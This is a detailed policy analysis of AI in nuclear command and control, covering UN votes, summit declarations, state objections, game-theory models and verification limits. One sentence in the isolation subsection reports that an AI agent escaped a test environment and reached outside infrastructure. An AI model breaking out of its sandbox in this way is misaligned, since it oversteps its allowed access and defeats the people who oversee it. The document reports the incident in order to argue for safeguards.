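The resolution may have won more support because it demanded no policy changes. The Assembly decided only to hold informal exchanges in Geneva, where states could discuss the Secretary-General's 2025 report, existing proposals and possible next steps.

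The exchanges took place from 15 to 17 June 2026 and were the first UN gathering of their kind, according to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026). The United States did not attend. Most of the discussion concerned conventional operations, including the Maven system that American forces had used to help identify targets in Iran. Many participants worried that faster decisions would leave less time for informed judgement and increase the risk of unintended escalation.

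Some speakers warned that AI in nuclear command could cause escalation, and many insisted that people must make decisions about using nuclear weapons. The meeting produced no agreed statement on this point, and participants did not agree on what form new rules should take. The options ranged from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia's representative firmly opposed any binding measure.

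Participants largely agreed that more consultations would be useful. Song Si-Jin, the South Korean ambassador, suggested that governments spend the following months considering what the Assembly should do in the autumn. The breadth of these exchanges limits their practical value for nuclear command. Delegates divide their time between targeting software, planning tools and many other uses, and the subject attracts wide support partly because governments can talk about it without discussing their nuclear forces.

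### The summits on responsible military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea had also started a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM. The summits take place outside the UN, and each government chooses whether to endorse the resulting documents. A government that refuses cannot block a document, but it also takes on no commitment.

About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Call to Action at the first summit in The Hague in February 2023. Israel attended but did not endorse it, and the organisers did not invite Russia. The text covered military AI in general and contained no specific promise on nuclear weapons.

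The United States used the same summit to launch its own political declaration, which did include a provision for human control and involvement in actions critical to nuclear decisions. But it removed that provision, the only one on the subject, from the revised version it opened to other governments in November 2023. The United States kept the promise as national policy.

The next summit, in Seoul in September 2024, went furthest on nuclear weapons. Its Blueprint for Action repeats the 2022 promise by the United States, Britain and France to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions to use nuclear weapons. Governments added that this should not undermine the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons, which addresses the concern Zimbabwe later raised about resolution 80/23. About 60 countries endorsed the Blueprint, including the United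 States, Britain, France and Pakistan.

China attended the Seoul meeting but declined to endorse the Blueprint. Two months later, Xi accepted the much narrower sentence with Biden in Lima. China may have found the Blueprint's nuclear passage too broad, since it covers the information that leads to a decision as well as the decision itself. But the passage was only one part of the Blueprint, so China may have had other reasons for refusing. India, Israel, Russia and North Korea did not endorse it either.

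Support fell at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed its principles on military AI. Britain and France were among them, but the United States and China declined. The principles covered human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, testing and training. It is uncertain how far they preserved the nuclear commitment from Seoul.

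In its report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference three months after the American refusal, the Trump administration repeated Washington's promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control. But the refusal left the summits without the country that had written much of the nuclear wording. Governments that want to keep the Seoul sentence could try to restore support for it at the next summit, due in Nairobi in April 2027.

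## Why do states refuse a binding commitment?

No nuclear-armed government is known to have argued that a machine should be free to order a nuclear launch. The governments that opposed resolution 80/23 or abstained objected to other things, such as how the text described AI, the resolution's timing and the UN's involvement. Most of these objections are reasons to change a treaty rather than to refuse one. The governments probably also had unstated motives, including secrecy and fear of setting a precedent, but the evidence for those is indirect.

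The best sources for states' reasons are explanations of vote, in which governments formally state why they voted as they did. Speakers in the First Committee had five minutes each to cover all the nuclear resolutions, so most said only a few sentences about AI.

### The text neglects AI's benefits

On 31 October 2025 France read out a joint *Explanation of vote* (2025) for itself, the United Kingdom and the United States. The three governments said that the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI, but did not say which benefits. They gave no other reason for opposing it, and repeated their promise of human control over all actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions.

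Several other governments made much the same complaint but voted differently. Their statements appear in two automatic transcripts from UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025) and *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

| State | Complaint about the text | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| France, United Kingdom, United States | Does not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits | Against |
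| Japan | AI's risks and opportunities need to be in balance | Abstained |
| India | AI could improve NC3, and nobody should stigmatise a whole technology | Abstained |
| Australia | Needed more balance and more about opportunities | In favour |
| Switzerland | Could have better highlighted how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war | In favour |

The complaint is reasonable, since AI might reduce false alarms. But the resolution's demands would not stop a government from using AI in early warning, as long as people stayed in control. Australia and Switzerland evidently thought the imbalance too minor to justify withholding their votes.

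Mexico had also tried to address its critics' concerns, beginning consultations in July 2025 and revising the draft in response to proposals. Switzerland praised the changes for making the text more balanced, and Japan also valued them. Egypt, which voted in favour, regretted that the sponsors had given up much of the draft's ambition and that the nuclear-weapon states "still elected to turn their back".

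Mexico's concessions won over no nuclear-armed state, though they may have won some votes elsewhere. The sponsors could test the Western objection by adding a paragraph on AI's benefits to a future resolution. If Britain and France still voted against it, the earlier lack of such a paragraph was probably not their main concern. The objection would be much stronger against a total ban on AI in NC3, which would rule out the benefits along with the risks.

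### It is too early, and nuclear-armed states should talk first

Russia's delegate said on 30 October that it was "counterproductive" to separate AI in nuclear systems from the rest of strategic stability, and that the discussion belonged primarily among states with nuclear weapons because it touched "extremely sensitive issues". He also called the resolution premature, because governments had no shared understanding of what AI or human control meant. Without agreed terms, he said, any commitments would be speculative and open to different interpretations.

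The first argument is partly right. Only the nuclear-armed states can carry out a rule on nuclear launch, and Australia also called them "integral to any future discussions". But the resolution leaves them free to hold their own talks, and they have made little use of that freedom. When Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks in November 2026, they did not mention AI. Other countries also have a stake, since a nuclear war that began by mistake would affect them too.

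Russia's point about definitions is stronger, and some supporters of the resolution partly shared it. Switzerland said the text did not account for what is specific about human control over nuclear weapons or explain in enough detail how the follow-up work should proceed. It abstained on the paragraph about AI's technical weaknesses because the wording seemed to mix general digital risks with those specific to AI. It also thought the paragraph might overstate the danger by implying that AI errors could directly cause nuclear incidents.

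Still, the lack of a definition of AI affects only part of the resolution, because the first demand covers every nuclear command system, with or without AI. "Human control" needs a definition, but diplomats usually work out definitions while they negotiate. The experts in Geneva, Russians among them, agreed on what counts as an autonomous weapon after years of arguing over a draft. Russia has also used a vague term of its own, telling the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference that people play a "decisive role" in the nuclear field.

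In the same speech, Russia opposed a UN expert group on verifying nuclear disarmament because it did not want experts to develop methods before states knew what an agreement would contain. If Russia applied both positions to AI in nuclear command, states could not make commitments until they had agreed on concepts, and experts could not start technical work until states had outlined the commitments, so each group would be waiting for the other.

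India made a milder version of the argument. It said humans would decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but that AI in NC3 was "a very complex subject" that needed more deliberation. Unlike Russia, India did not urge other governments to vote against the text.

### The text leaves out other risks and differences between states

Pakistan's reasons for abstaining are available only second-hand. Mennesson and Harjani report that it criticized the resolution for not covering the full range of AI-related nuclear risks and for overlooking differences in how nuclear-armed states run their command systems and how much they disclose about them.

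The first criticism is accurate, because resolution 80/23 covers only AI inside NC3. Pakistan may well worry more about AI that helps India find Pakistani missiles than about an automatic launch, since India has larger conventional forces. But states often begin with a partial rule. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and left underground tests for later. Egypt said AI posed real risks throughout the life cycle of nuclear weapons, but still voted for a text that covers only command systems.

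The second criticism is a weaker objection to this text, because the Assembly asked only for voluntary reports and let governments withhold anything that would harm national security. A treaty could not be so flexible, since a party that could withhold whatever it liked would give the others little reassurance. Pakistan's point would therefore matter more in treaty negotiations than it did in 2025.

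China's reasons are the least clear. Mennesson and Harjani say only that its reasoning resembled that of the other nuclear-weapon states. On 30 October, China's delegate explained its vote on a different resolution, Japan's annual one on disarmament, by saying that nuclear transparency measures should be voluntary and fit each country's conditions, not become uniform standards. China may have disliked the request in resolution 80/23 to publish a policy on human control for the same reason. But resolution 80/23 lets each government word its own policy, and China had already joined the United States in endorsing a sentence on human control.

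### The UN should not control AI

The United States gave a much broader reason for opposing the other 2025 resolution, on military AI in general. In its *Explanation of vote*, it said it would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It argued that the resolution could lead to centralised control over a critical technology and American forces, and that deciding AI's future at the UN would violate national sovereignty and "stifle innovation".

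The United States had voted for a similar resolution a year earlier. Klare, writing for the Arms Control Association, links the change in its vote to President Trump's aim of "global dominance in artificial intelligence" and to technology executives' claims that even mild international controls threaten their work. The vote was also part of a wider change in American voting, so some of the opposition was to UN resolutions in general. Reaching Critical Will reports that the United States demanded votes on several texts that the committee had recently adopted without one, including texts on outer space and environmental rules in arms control.

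The fear of centralised control does not fit what the UN did. The resolution on military AI led to three days of informal talks, which the United States did not attend. Mexico told the committee that its nuclear resolution would cost nothing and create no new mechanism or process. The General Assembly also cannot impose a treaty on any state. In a 1923 judgment, the Permanent Court of International Justice called the right to enter into international agreements an attribute of sovereignty.

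The argument about innovation is more plausible for software with commercial uses, such as image analysis. There is no comparable market for software that launches nuclear missiles, so keeping the launch decision with a president would cost American companies very little.

The United States said it welcomed discussions outside the UN with other countries. It later refused, in February 2026, to endorse the voluntary principles from the A Coruña summit, which was outside the UN, but in November it reached its understanding with China on military AI. The American government seems to object more to making promises about AI in large groups than to making them at all.

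Other governments' views of the UN also depend on the subject. According to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), China called for restrictions on AI and closer cooperation at a Security Council meeting in September 2026, where the United States rejected global governance. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said opposing global rules would help some major powers keep their technological superiority. Two months later, a General Assembly committee passed a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, over Western opposition. Russia had explicitly excluded military uses from it. So China and Russia are willing to discuss AI at the UN, but neither voted for a text about AI in their nuclear forces.

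### Objections to a treaty on autonomous weapons

Several governments openly want autonomous conventional weapons, so their objections to a treaty on them are easier to understand. Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots told Newsweek that only about a dozen states opposed a binding treaty, while her organisation counted 130 in favour (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) describes the reluctant states as those that have the technology, which makes their opposition matter more than their number suggests.

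**The United States** relies on existing law and its own policies. In its 2025 statement, it called itself the "gold standard" for military AI and said its armed forces were the first to issue a policy on autonomous weapons. Before the November 2026 conference in Geneva, it proposed non-binding guidelines that states would draft over five years, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*.

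Existing law applies to these weapons, but as Mark Tsagas argues in The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026), it is uncertain how that law would work in practice. The United States partly accepts this, since it wants the Geneva experts to clarify how the law applies. Guidelines could provide some of that clarity without a treaty, but they would not bind other countries, and a later American president could abandon both the guidelines and the national policy.

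Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to ban systems that people cannot adequately understand, predict or control. An army that already avoids such weapons would give up little by accepting his proposal and would gain a rule it could hold others to.

**Russia** says it has seen no convincing case for a new prohibition and that autonomy can help armies comply with humanitarian law. Even if autonomy does help with some weapons, that does not justify keeping weapons that nobody could use lawfully, and the two-tier approach would allow the rest. Russia also used procedure to slow the talks. On the first day of the November conference, it blocked the agenda by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session, which no other state supported. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian objections also forced the cancellation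 of several formal meetings.

**Israel** also opposed binding rules in November, but the news reports give no detailed Israeli reasoning. Explaining its opposition to the nuclear ban treaty in 2025, Israel criticized disarmament efforts that ignore "the relevant security and stability context" and said states should have negotiated in the appropriate forum. It may have similar objections to a treaty on autonomous weapons, because some of its enemies are armed groups that would not join. But humanitarian law already binds Israel even when its enemies violate that law. The objection about the forum would not apply in Geneva, where Israel takes part and can block any decision.

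**India** has asked for more time and for exchanges of national practice. After more than a decade of talks, that is hard to distinguish from a refusal, but India's position is less closed than Russia's. The Observer Research Foundation notes that in October 2025 India called human judgement and oversight essential in military AI, and presented a framework for trustworthy AI that covers reliability, safety, transparency, fairness and privacy. The foundation also warns that India "cannot afford doctrinal rigidity" while armies are adopting AI so quickly. India may be postponing rules until it knows which weapons it will want.

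### Motives that governments seldom state

The stated reasons do not fully explain why governments that accept human control voted against a resolution demanding it. Four other motives are plausible, but they are inferred from voting records and statements on related subjects, and no government has confirmed any of them as its reason for refusing a treaty.

The best-supported explanation is that states fear setting a precedent. In their joint statement, the three Western powers said they did not accept that the nuclear ban treaty contributes "in any way" to customary international law. Pakistan and Israel had said much the same a day earlier. Customary law generally does not bind a state that consistently objected to a rule while it was forming. A nuclear-armed state therefore has a legal reason to oppose UN texts about its arsenal, even when it agrees with much of their content.

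Mennesson and Harjani similarly suggest that the nuclear-weapon states wanted to guard against new expectations about their behaviour. If the Assembly could demand human control, it might later demand limits on alert levels or targeting. The Western powers also watch the wording of such texts closely. In the same statement, they criticised another resolution for describing arrangements to defend allies with nuclear weapons as "hastening nuclear decision-making".

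The resolution's connection to disarmament may have added to the concern. The UN General Assembly began it by calling the total elimination of nuclear weapons "the only absolute guarantee" against their use. The P5 had accepted the same idea in the final document of the 2010 Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, so this sentence alone probably did not decide their votes. Britain and France also endorsed the Seoul summit declaration, which contained their own promise on human control. They seem more comfortable repeating that promise in a voluntary document than having states without nuclear weapons demand it.

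The second motive is secrecy, which Russia came close to stating when it called the subject "extremely sensitive". Secrecy is a weak reason to oppose resolution 80/23, which lets governments keep details to themselves, but a much better reason to resist a treaty limiting AI in warning and planning.

A country with a small arsenal may also hesitate because it fears that a first strike would destroy its leaders and most of its weapons. The Observer Research Foundation notes that India faces two nuclear-armed neighbours and had violent crises with China in 2020 and Pakistan in 2025. It recommends improving India's nuclear command so that the country could still retaliate after an attack. But the foundation sees little sign that India will automate its command in the short to medium term, because political leaders keep tight control over the weapons. India may not want to give up the option of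 automation, even though it does not currently need it.

North Korea is in a weaker position than India, and its 2022 law already provides for "automatic" retaliation. Its delegate told the First Committee that no resolution should put the country's right to nuclear weapons up for discussion. That objection alone would be reason to vote against resolution 80/23, whatever North Korea thinks about AI. A treaty could partly address the fears of vulnerable states by letting them withdraw after giving notice, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does. Other countries would then at least know that a government was reconsidering its promise.

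The last motive is to preserve ambiguity. If an enemy doesn't know whether retaliation would be automatic, it cannot be confident that killing the leadership would prevent a response. Russia has never fully explained how Perimeter works, and Israel does not confirm that it has nuclear weapons. But ambiguity also makes rivals worry about accidents, and the experiment with British MPs gives little reason to think that automation makes a threat more credible. This motive cannot explain the American, British and French votes, because all three countries say openly that people control their weapons.

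### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

Many governments worry that a rule would restrain them but not their enemies. Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, made this point more generally in November 2026 when he warned against "quoting laws to men with swords", although he was not talking about autonomous weapons. At the A Coruña summit, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the problem a "prisoner's dilemma". His government helped to start those summits, so he was describing an obstacle to rules that it wants.

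In such a dilemma, each side gains by cheating whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither cheated than if both did. The table shows this for two countries deciding whether to deploy autonomous weapons that give them an advantage in battle. The first number in each cell is country A's score and the second is country B's. Higher scores are better, and the numbers are only illustrative.

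| | B holds back | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A deploys** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A scores 4 by deploying and 3 by holding back. If B deploys, A scores 2 by deploying and 1 by holding back. A therefore deploys whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. Each ends up with 2 points, although each would have scored 3 if both had held back.

A promise alone would not change these scores, but a treaty that penalized violations could. Suppose the other parties detect a violation with probability *d* and impose a penalty of *c* points. If its rival complies, a country expects 4 − *dc* points for violating the treaty and 3 for complying, so it complies only if *dc* is greater than 1. The same condition holds if the rival cheats. If the parties detected one violation in five, the penalty would have to exceed 5 points, which is more than the gap between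 the best and worst outcomes in the table.

Brekelmans's comparison fits many conventional weapons but fits automated nuclear launch much less well, because a government may gain nothing by letting a machine start a war. An accidental launch would probably bring retaliation against that government's own cities. The next table gives country A's scores under two assumptions about nuclear launch.

| Outcome | Automation brings no advantage | A would want to match an automated rival |
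|---|---|---|
| Both keep a person in charge | 4 | 4 |
| Only A automates | 3 | 3 |
| Only B automates | 2 | 1 |
| Both automate | 1 | 2 |

Under the first assumption, A does best by keeping a person in charge whatever B does. A therefore faces no dilemma and would follow the rule even without a treaty. A would still benefit from B's promise, because B's automation would endanger A. Refusing a treaty makes little military sense in this case, so the refusal must have another cause, such as fear of a precedent or distrust of the UN.

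Under the second assumption, a government dislikes automation but fears being slower than a rival that has adopted it. It prefers to keep a person in charge if its rival does the same, and to automate if its rival automates. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B keeping a person in charge. A then expects 1 + 3*p* points from keeping a person in charge and 2 + *p* from automating, so it keeps a person in charge if *p* is above one half.

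The unverifiable statements that the NSCAI commissioners proposed could help in this case. If a credible statement raised A's confidence in B from 40% to 60%, A would choose restraint. Silence or vague wording would be dangerous for the same reason, because it could push A's confidence below one half when neither country wanted to automate. A suspicious government might demand much more certainty than these scores imply, because being wrong could mean its own destruction.

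A vulnerable state that believes only automatic retaliation would deter a strike on its leaders may want to automate launch decisions even if its rival keeps people in charge. It fears the rival's ability to destroy its forces, so a promise that the rival's own launches will stay under human control offers little reassurance. It would need a different concession, such as limits on the weapons that threaten its command posts.

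The prisoner's dilemma applies more strongly the more of NC3 a proposed rule covers. A table by Alice Saltini, which the Observer Research Foundation reproduces, shows American, Chinese and Russian interest in AI for early warning, decision support and targeting. Russian sources also mention AI for planning retaliation. The foundation concludes that all three countries seek a competitive advantage, so each would hesitate to give up such tools while the others kept them.

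Some uses of AI can benefit both sides. If better software made Russia's early warning more accurate, the United States would also be safer, because Russia would be less likely to respond to a false alarm. AI that finds mobile missile launchers creates something much closer to a true prisoner's dilemma. Each country would want it whether or not its rival had it, yet both might be safer if neither did.

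## Could human control be defined and checked?

A treaty could define human control over the launch decision fairly precisely, but no known method would let other governments confirm that a state was complying. Rules on warning and planning software would be harder to define and no easier to check. Any treaty would therefore depend heavily on each government's wish to keep control of its nuclear weapons.

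### Three wordings and four systems

Governments have described the scope of human control in three main ways. Biden and Xi referred only to "the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States, Britain and France promised human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" such decisions. The UN General Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems in general.

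Two governments could accept the same formula and mean different things by it. Before the Washington summit of September 2026, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai urged the United States and China to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control". He feared they might otherwise use identical language to justify different levels of autonomy, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Four hypothetical systems show how much the formulas leave open:

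- **Automatic retaliation.** A leader switches the system on in a crisis. If it loses contact with the leadership and detects nuclear explosions on national territory, it fires missiles without asking anyone.
- **Warning fusion.** AI combines satellite and radar data and shows officers one estimate of the chance that an attack is under way.
- **Option ranking.** AI compares prepared strike plans and puts one at the top of the president's list.
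- **Order routing.** After the president has given a valid order, AI chooses which satellites, radio links or aircraft will carry it.

No government has published definitions that would settle these cases, so the answers in the table are interpretations.

| System | Humans make the decision to use nuclear weapons | Humans control all actions critical to informing and executing it | Human control and oversight of all NC3 |
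|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic retaliation | Unclear: switching it on might count as the decision | Prohibited, because software carries out the launch | Probably prohibited, because leaders cannot oversee it after losing contact |
| Warning fusion | Allowed | Allowed if officers can check the original readings | Allowed if officers supervise it |
| Option ranking | Allowed | Probably allowed if planners review the ranking | Allowed if planners supervise it |
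| Order routing | Allowed | Unclear: choosing a route may be critical to execution | Allowed if operators can take over |

The narrowest formula clearly allows three of the systems and might allow all four. The formula on informing and executing could instead be too strict, because a literal reading could require a person to choose the route of every message, which would be slow and might stop a valid order from getting through. To avoid this, drafters could let software carry an order but forbid it to create, change or validate one.

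The United States already uses simpler, rule-based software to fuse warning data from several command centres, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). None of the three formulas would distinguish this software from a machine-learning replacement, even though officers might find the replacement's errors much harder to trace.

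A treaty has to specify which functions need human control and how much control each one needs. The General Assembly's demand covers a broad range of functions but sets a weak standard, while Biden and Xi used a stronger standard for a single function.

The list of functions would also differ between countries. In India, Su and colleagues explain, only a political council can authorise nuclear use, and an executive council informs its decision. A rule about the decision alone would apply to the political council, while a rule about "informing" the decision would also cover any software the executive council used.

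### When a person only approves

Suppose that warning software reports an attack with 97% confidence, planning software recommends a strike, and the president has six minutes to press "approve" or "reject". The president may do nothing except agree with the software. The arrangement would probably still satisfy all three formulas, because a person makes the decision, officers take part in preparing it, and somebody supervises the software.

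The usual definition of a human in the loop is arguably met even when an official accepts the software's first suggestion. The Arms Control Association quotes a 2012 Pentagon definition, under which a weapon must require "human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets". Saltini cites reports that Israeli personnel acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that identified suspected Hamas operatives. She warns that fast software could turn operators into mere observers.

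Gryazin's commentary for the European Leadership Network sets out minimum conditions for real control. Decision-makers must know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence levels, and have the authority and time to disregard it. The president in the example has the authority, but whether the other conditions are met depends on what the screen shows, what advisers can explain and how long they have to explain it.

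Giving the leader enough time to decide is the hardest condition to meet, and a government that tried to meet it might have to give up launch on warning as well. A treaty would also need to ban timers that fire the missiles unless the leader objects.

Armed forces could measure how well officers check warnings before approving them by planting errors in exercises. If officers rejected 45 of 50 false attack warnings over several years, they would be using their own judgement, but if they rejected only two, their approval would have become a formality. Trainers would also have to include correct warnings of simulated attacks, because officers who distrusted every warning would otherwise get a perfect score. The exercises would need realistic deadlines, since experts at the Federation of American Scientists' workshop were less worried about AI outputs that people could check without time pressure.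 Officers may still behave differently when they suspect a drill.

### What a workable rule might say

A treaty could ban any use of nuclear weapons unless a person orders it after learning of the attack or other event that is supposed to justify it. This would outlaw automatic retaliation without affecting guidance computers or early-warning software. A leader could still delegate launch authority in advance to an officer who judges the situation when it arises, but not to software that applies conditions the leader set earlier. The rule would also bar Russia from sending out a Poseidon torpedo programmed to attack if it lost contact with Moscow.

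The words "any use" would be controversial. McGuire told ChinaTalk that the initial decision clearly requires a human, but that once nuclear weapons are flying, leaders will delegate decisions and AI may make many of them, possibly including whether to use more nuclear weapons. Vaddi described a future president approving one overall plan, which autonomous weapons already in the region then carry out without separate approval for each strike. He reads "positive human actions" in the 2025 defence act as requiring commanders to take part as well.

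If a treaty covered only the first launch, machines could continue a nuclear war that leaders were trying to stop. But a president who authorises a plan with 100 missiles cannot realistically approve each one separately. A reasonable compromise would require a new human order for any strike outside the approved plan and ensure that people can cancel strikes that have not yet happened.

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose limiting the risk of an accident instead of prescribing a human role. They borrow the idea from nuclear power, where by 1986 the American regulator had set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. They suggest a similar limit for nuclear command, such as one accidental launch in ten million years. Analysts would list the ways an accident could begin and estimate the chance that every safeguard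 would then fail.

To see how this works, suppose AI produces a convincing false warning once every ten years. Backup systems, officers and the president each fail to stop it one time in a hundred. The annual risk of an accidental launch is then:

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001, or one in ten million

If officers come to trust the software and miss half of its errors, the risk rises fiftyfold, even though the same people still approve the same steps. This is the best argument for the approach, because both cases would satisfy a promise to keep a human in the loop. In reality the safeguards would also affect one another, since a president is less likely to doubt a warning that officers have already accepted.

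Nobody could confirm from experience that the annual risk is as low as one in ten million. About 80 years without an accidental launch would still be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with an annual risk as high as one in 27. Confirming the lower figure at that level would take about 30 million years without a launch. Saltini and Pan accept that reliable numbers may be impossible to get, but think that trying to produce them would still expose the weakness of promises about human control.

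Their limit would also permit a fully automatic launch system if analysts calculated that it was safe enough, which conflicts with the principle that several governments and the Rome participants have endorsed. Risk estimates would be more useful for helping a government find weak points in its own system than for replacing the rule.

### Why inspectors could not simply look

Arms control has worked best with objects that people can count. Satellites can photograph missile silos and submarine bases, and many treaties bar the parties from interfering with each other's monitoring. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that inspectors made hundreds of on-site visits in the first few years of START I, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet strategic weapons.

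Inspectors have nothing similar to count in launch software. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that experts can check physical measurements against objective standards, but have no comparable method for AI. Research into how neural networks work internally has not yet produced evidence that all AI experts would accept. Even if inspectors fully understood a program, its owner could replace it after they left.

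Software can also behave differently during an inspection. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. The regulators could buy the cars and drive them on ordinary roads, but foreign inspectors could not test a nuclear command system during a real nuclear crisis.

Some researchers would monitor hardware instead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes Baker's argument that AI verification might be manageable if it focused on hardware such as chips. Monitoring chips makes sense for agreements on training very large models, which need vast numbers of advanced chips. But it would do little to prevent automatic launch, since Soviet designers planned such a system in the 1970s with far simpler computers.

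Cryptography could help with the narrower problem of proving that a particular model produced a particular answer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites an experiment in which generating such a proof for a single output of Llama-13B, a language model, took 803 seconds. At more than 13 minutes per answer, this would be too slow for a launch decision but possibly acceptable for an audit. The proof would not show that the inspected model was the one connected to the missiles, or that a person had made the decision.

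A thorough inspection would have to follow the path of an order from the leader to the weapons. This could reveal where the backup command posts are, which links carry orders and how long forces wait after losing contact. An enemy could use that information to cut leaders off from their forces. A government that feared such an attack would have more reason to automate retaliation, so an intrusive inspection might encourage the automation that the treaty prohibits.

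In the late 1990s American and Russian specialists worked with the International Atomic Energy Agency on a way to check secret nuclear components without revealing their details. The equipment, called an "information barrier", would measure a component but display only a pass or fail result. No equivalent is publicly known for an entire command network, which has thousands of connections and changes with each upgrade.

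### What the proposed measures could show

Without inspections, governments can still use confidence-building measures, which make their conduct easier to predict but do not prove compliance. Even modest reassurance could be valuable. Experts at the Federation of American Scientists' workshop worried that a state might assume the worst and believe a rival's early-warning system could trigger a launch automatically.

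| Measure | What it could show | What it would leave uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Published doctrine | Which actions a government says need a person | Whether its forces follow the rules |
| National fail-safe reviews | Weaknesses, at least to the state itself | What the reviewers found, if the results are secret |
| Physical isolation and one-way data links | That a machine cannot send commands over an inspected connection | Whether another connection exists |
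| Two-person procedures | That a launch from a particular post takes two people | Whether another launch route bypasses them |
| Demonstrations | That a system waited for a person on that day | Whether it has a hidden mode |
| Exchanges of test methods | That experts know how to look for errors | Whether they run the tests and act on the results |
| Incident hotlines | That a government will explain an event quickly | Whether the explanation is true |

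**Isolation** comes closest to something inspectors could check. A one-way data link is hardware, such as an optical cable with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. Nuclear forces could use one to send data on their readiness to a planning AI, which could not send anything back. Warning AI could display its results on a screen, and an officer would need a separate terminal to pass on an order.

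An inspector could examine the link without reading any secret software. In a recent incident, an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and reached outside infrastructure. Gryazin sees the incident as a reason for layered barriers of this kind, but says it does not show that a language model could break into nuclear command systems.

Two-person procedures are already common. American land-based missile crews have two officers, and both must act to launch. Russia could show visitors a similar arrangement, but the command rockets of its backup system, Perimeter, can launch silo-based missiles without any action by the missiles' crews. Visitors would therefore have to see Perimeter too, which is probably what Russia would least want to show them.

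Demonstrations could build on existing tests. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* lists annual launches through the American airborne control system and simulated launches of Minuteman missiles twice a year. The tests are publicly known, but their performance data are secret. Foreign observers at such a test could see that a missile does nothing until a crew acts, even if they were not shown the data.

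**Fail-safe reviews** would mostly benefit the state that conducts them. Gryazin wants reviewers to check whether anyone could corrupt data or AI outputs, whether responsibility is clear and whether people can interrupt automated processes. He also wants states to repeat the reviews as technology changes. The reviews matter because a government could lose control by accident, for example if engineers connected two networks for convenience or officers gradually stopped questioning the software.

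Other proposals would help reviewers know what to look for. The Future of Life Institute and its partner want international standards for testing AI in NC3, and backup algorithms trained on different data from the main ones. The Arms Control Association, the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network are developing specific safeguards in a project called Firebreaks. According to the European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* page, the three groups will first assess the safeguards for the United States, using tabletop exercises and other feedback, then ask experts on other countries' forces whether the safeguards would work there.

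Hotlines work only if somebody answers. Chinese officials refused calls from their American counterparts in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by The Straits Times, says that no Chinese official wants to communicate until the top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days. Both governments could approve a few messages in advance, such as "we did not order this and are investigating", so that a duty officer could send one without waiting for permission.

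These measures would be stronger together than any one alone. A government that wanted to hide an automatic launch system would have to keep its published rules, tests and hardware consistent with a false story. More people would have to know about the deception, and one of them might reveal it.

### Earlier agreements without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no formal verification system, shows how badly an unverified ban can fail. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

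Western governments had long suspected the Soviet Union of running a biological weapons programme, but they learned its scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992. Negotiators later tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the effort collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. Hiding nuclear launch software would take far fewer people and no laboratories.

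The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has a better record. It forbids states to put nuclear weapons in orbit but doesn't provide for inspections of satellites. There is no public evidence that any state has broken this ban. The Soviet Union came close when it tested a missile designed to put a warhead into orbit and bring it down before it had circled the Earth. The United States accepted that the tests were legal because the missiles carried no nuclear warheads and did not complete an orbit.

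The treaty probably succeeded partly because missiles on the ground and in submarines could do the same job more cheaply and reliably. Suspicion grew in February 2024, when American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for a new use, destroying satellites. Russia denied planning to put nuclear weapons in space, but in April it vetoed a UN Security Council resolution reaffirming the ban on them. Other governments had no agreed way to inspect a suspicious satellite.

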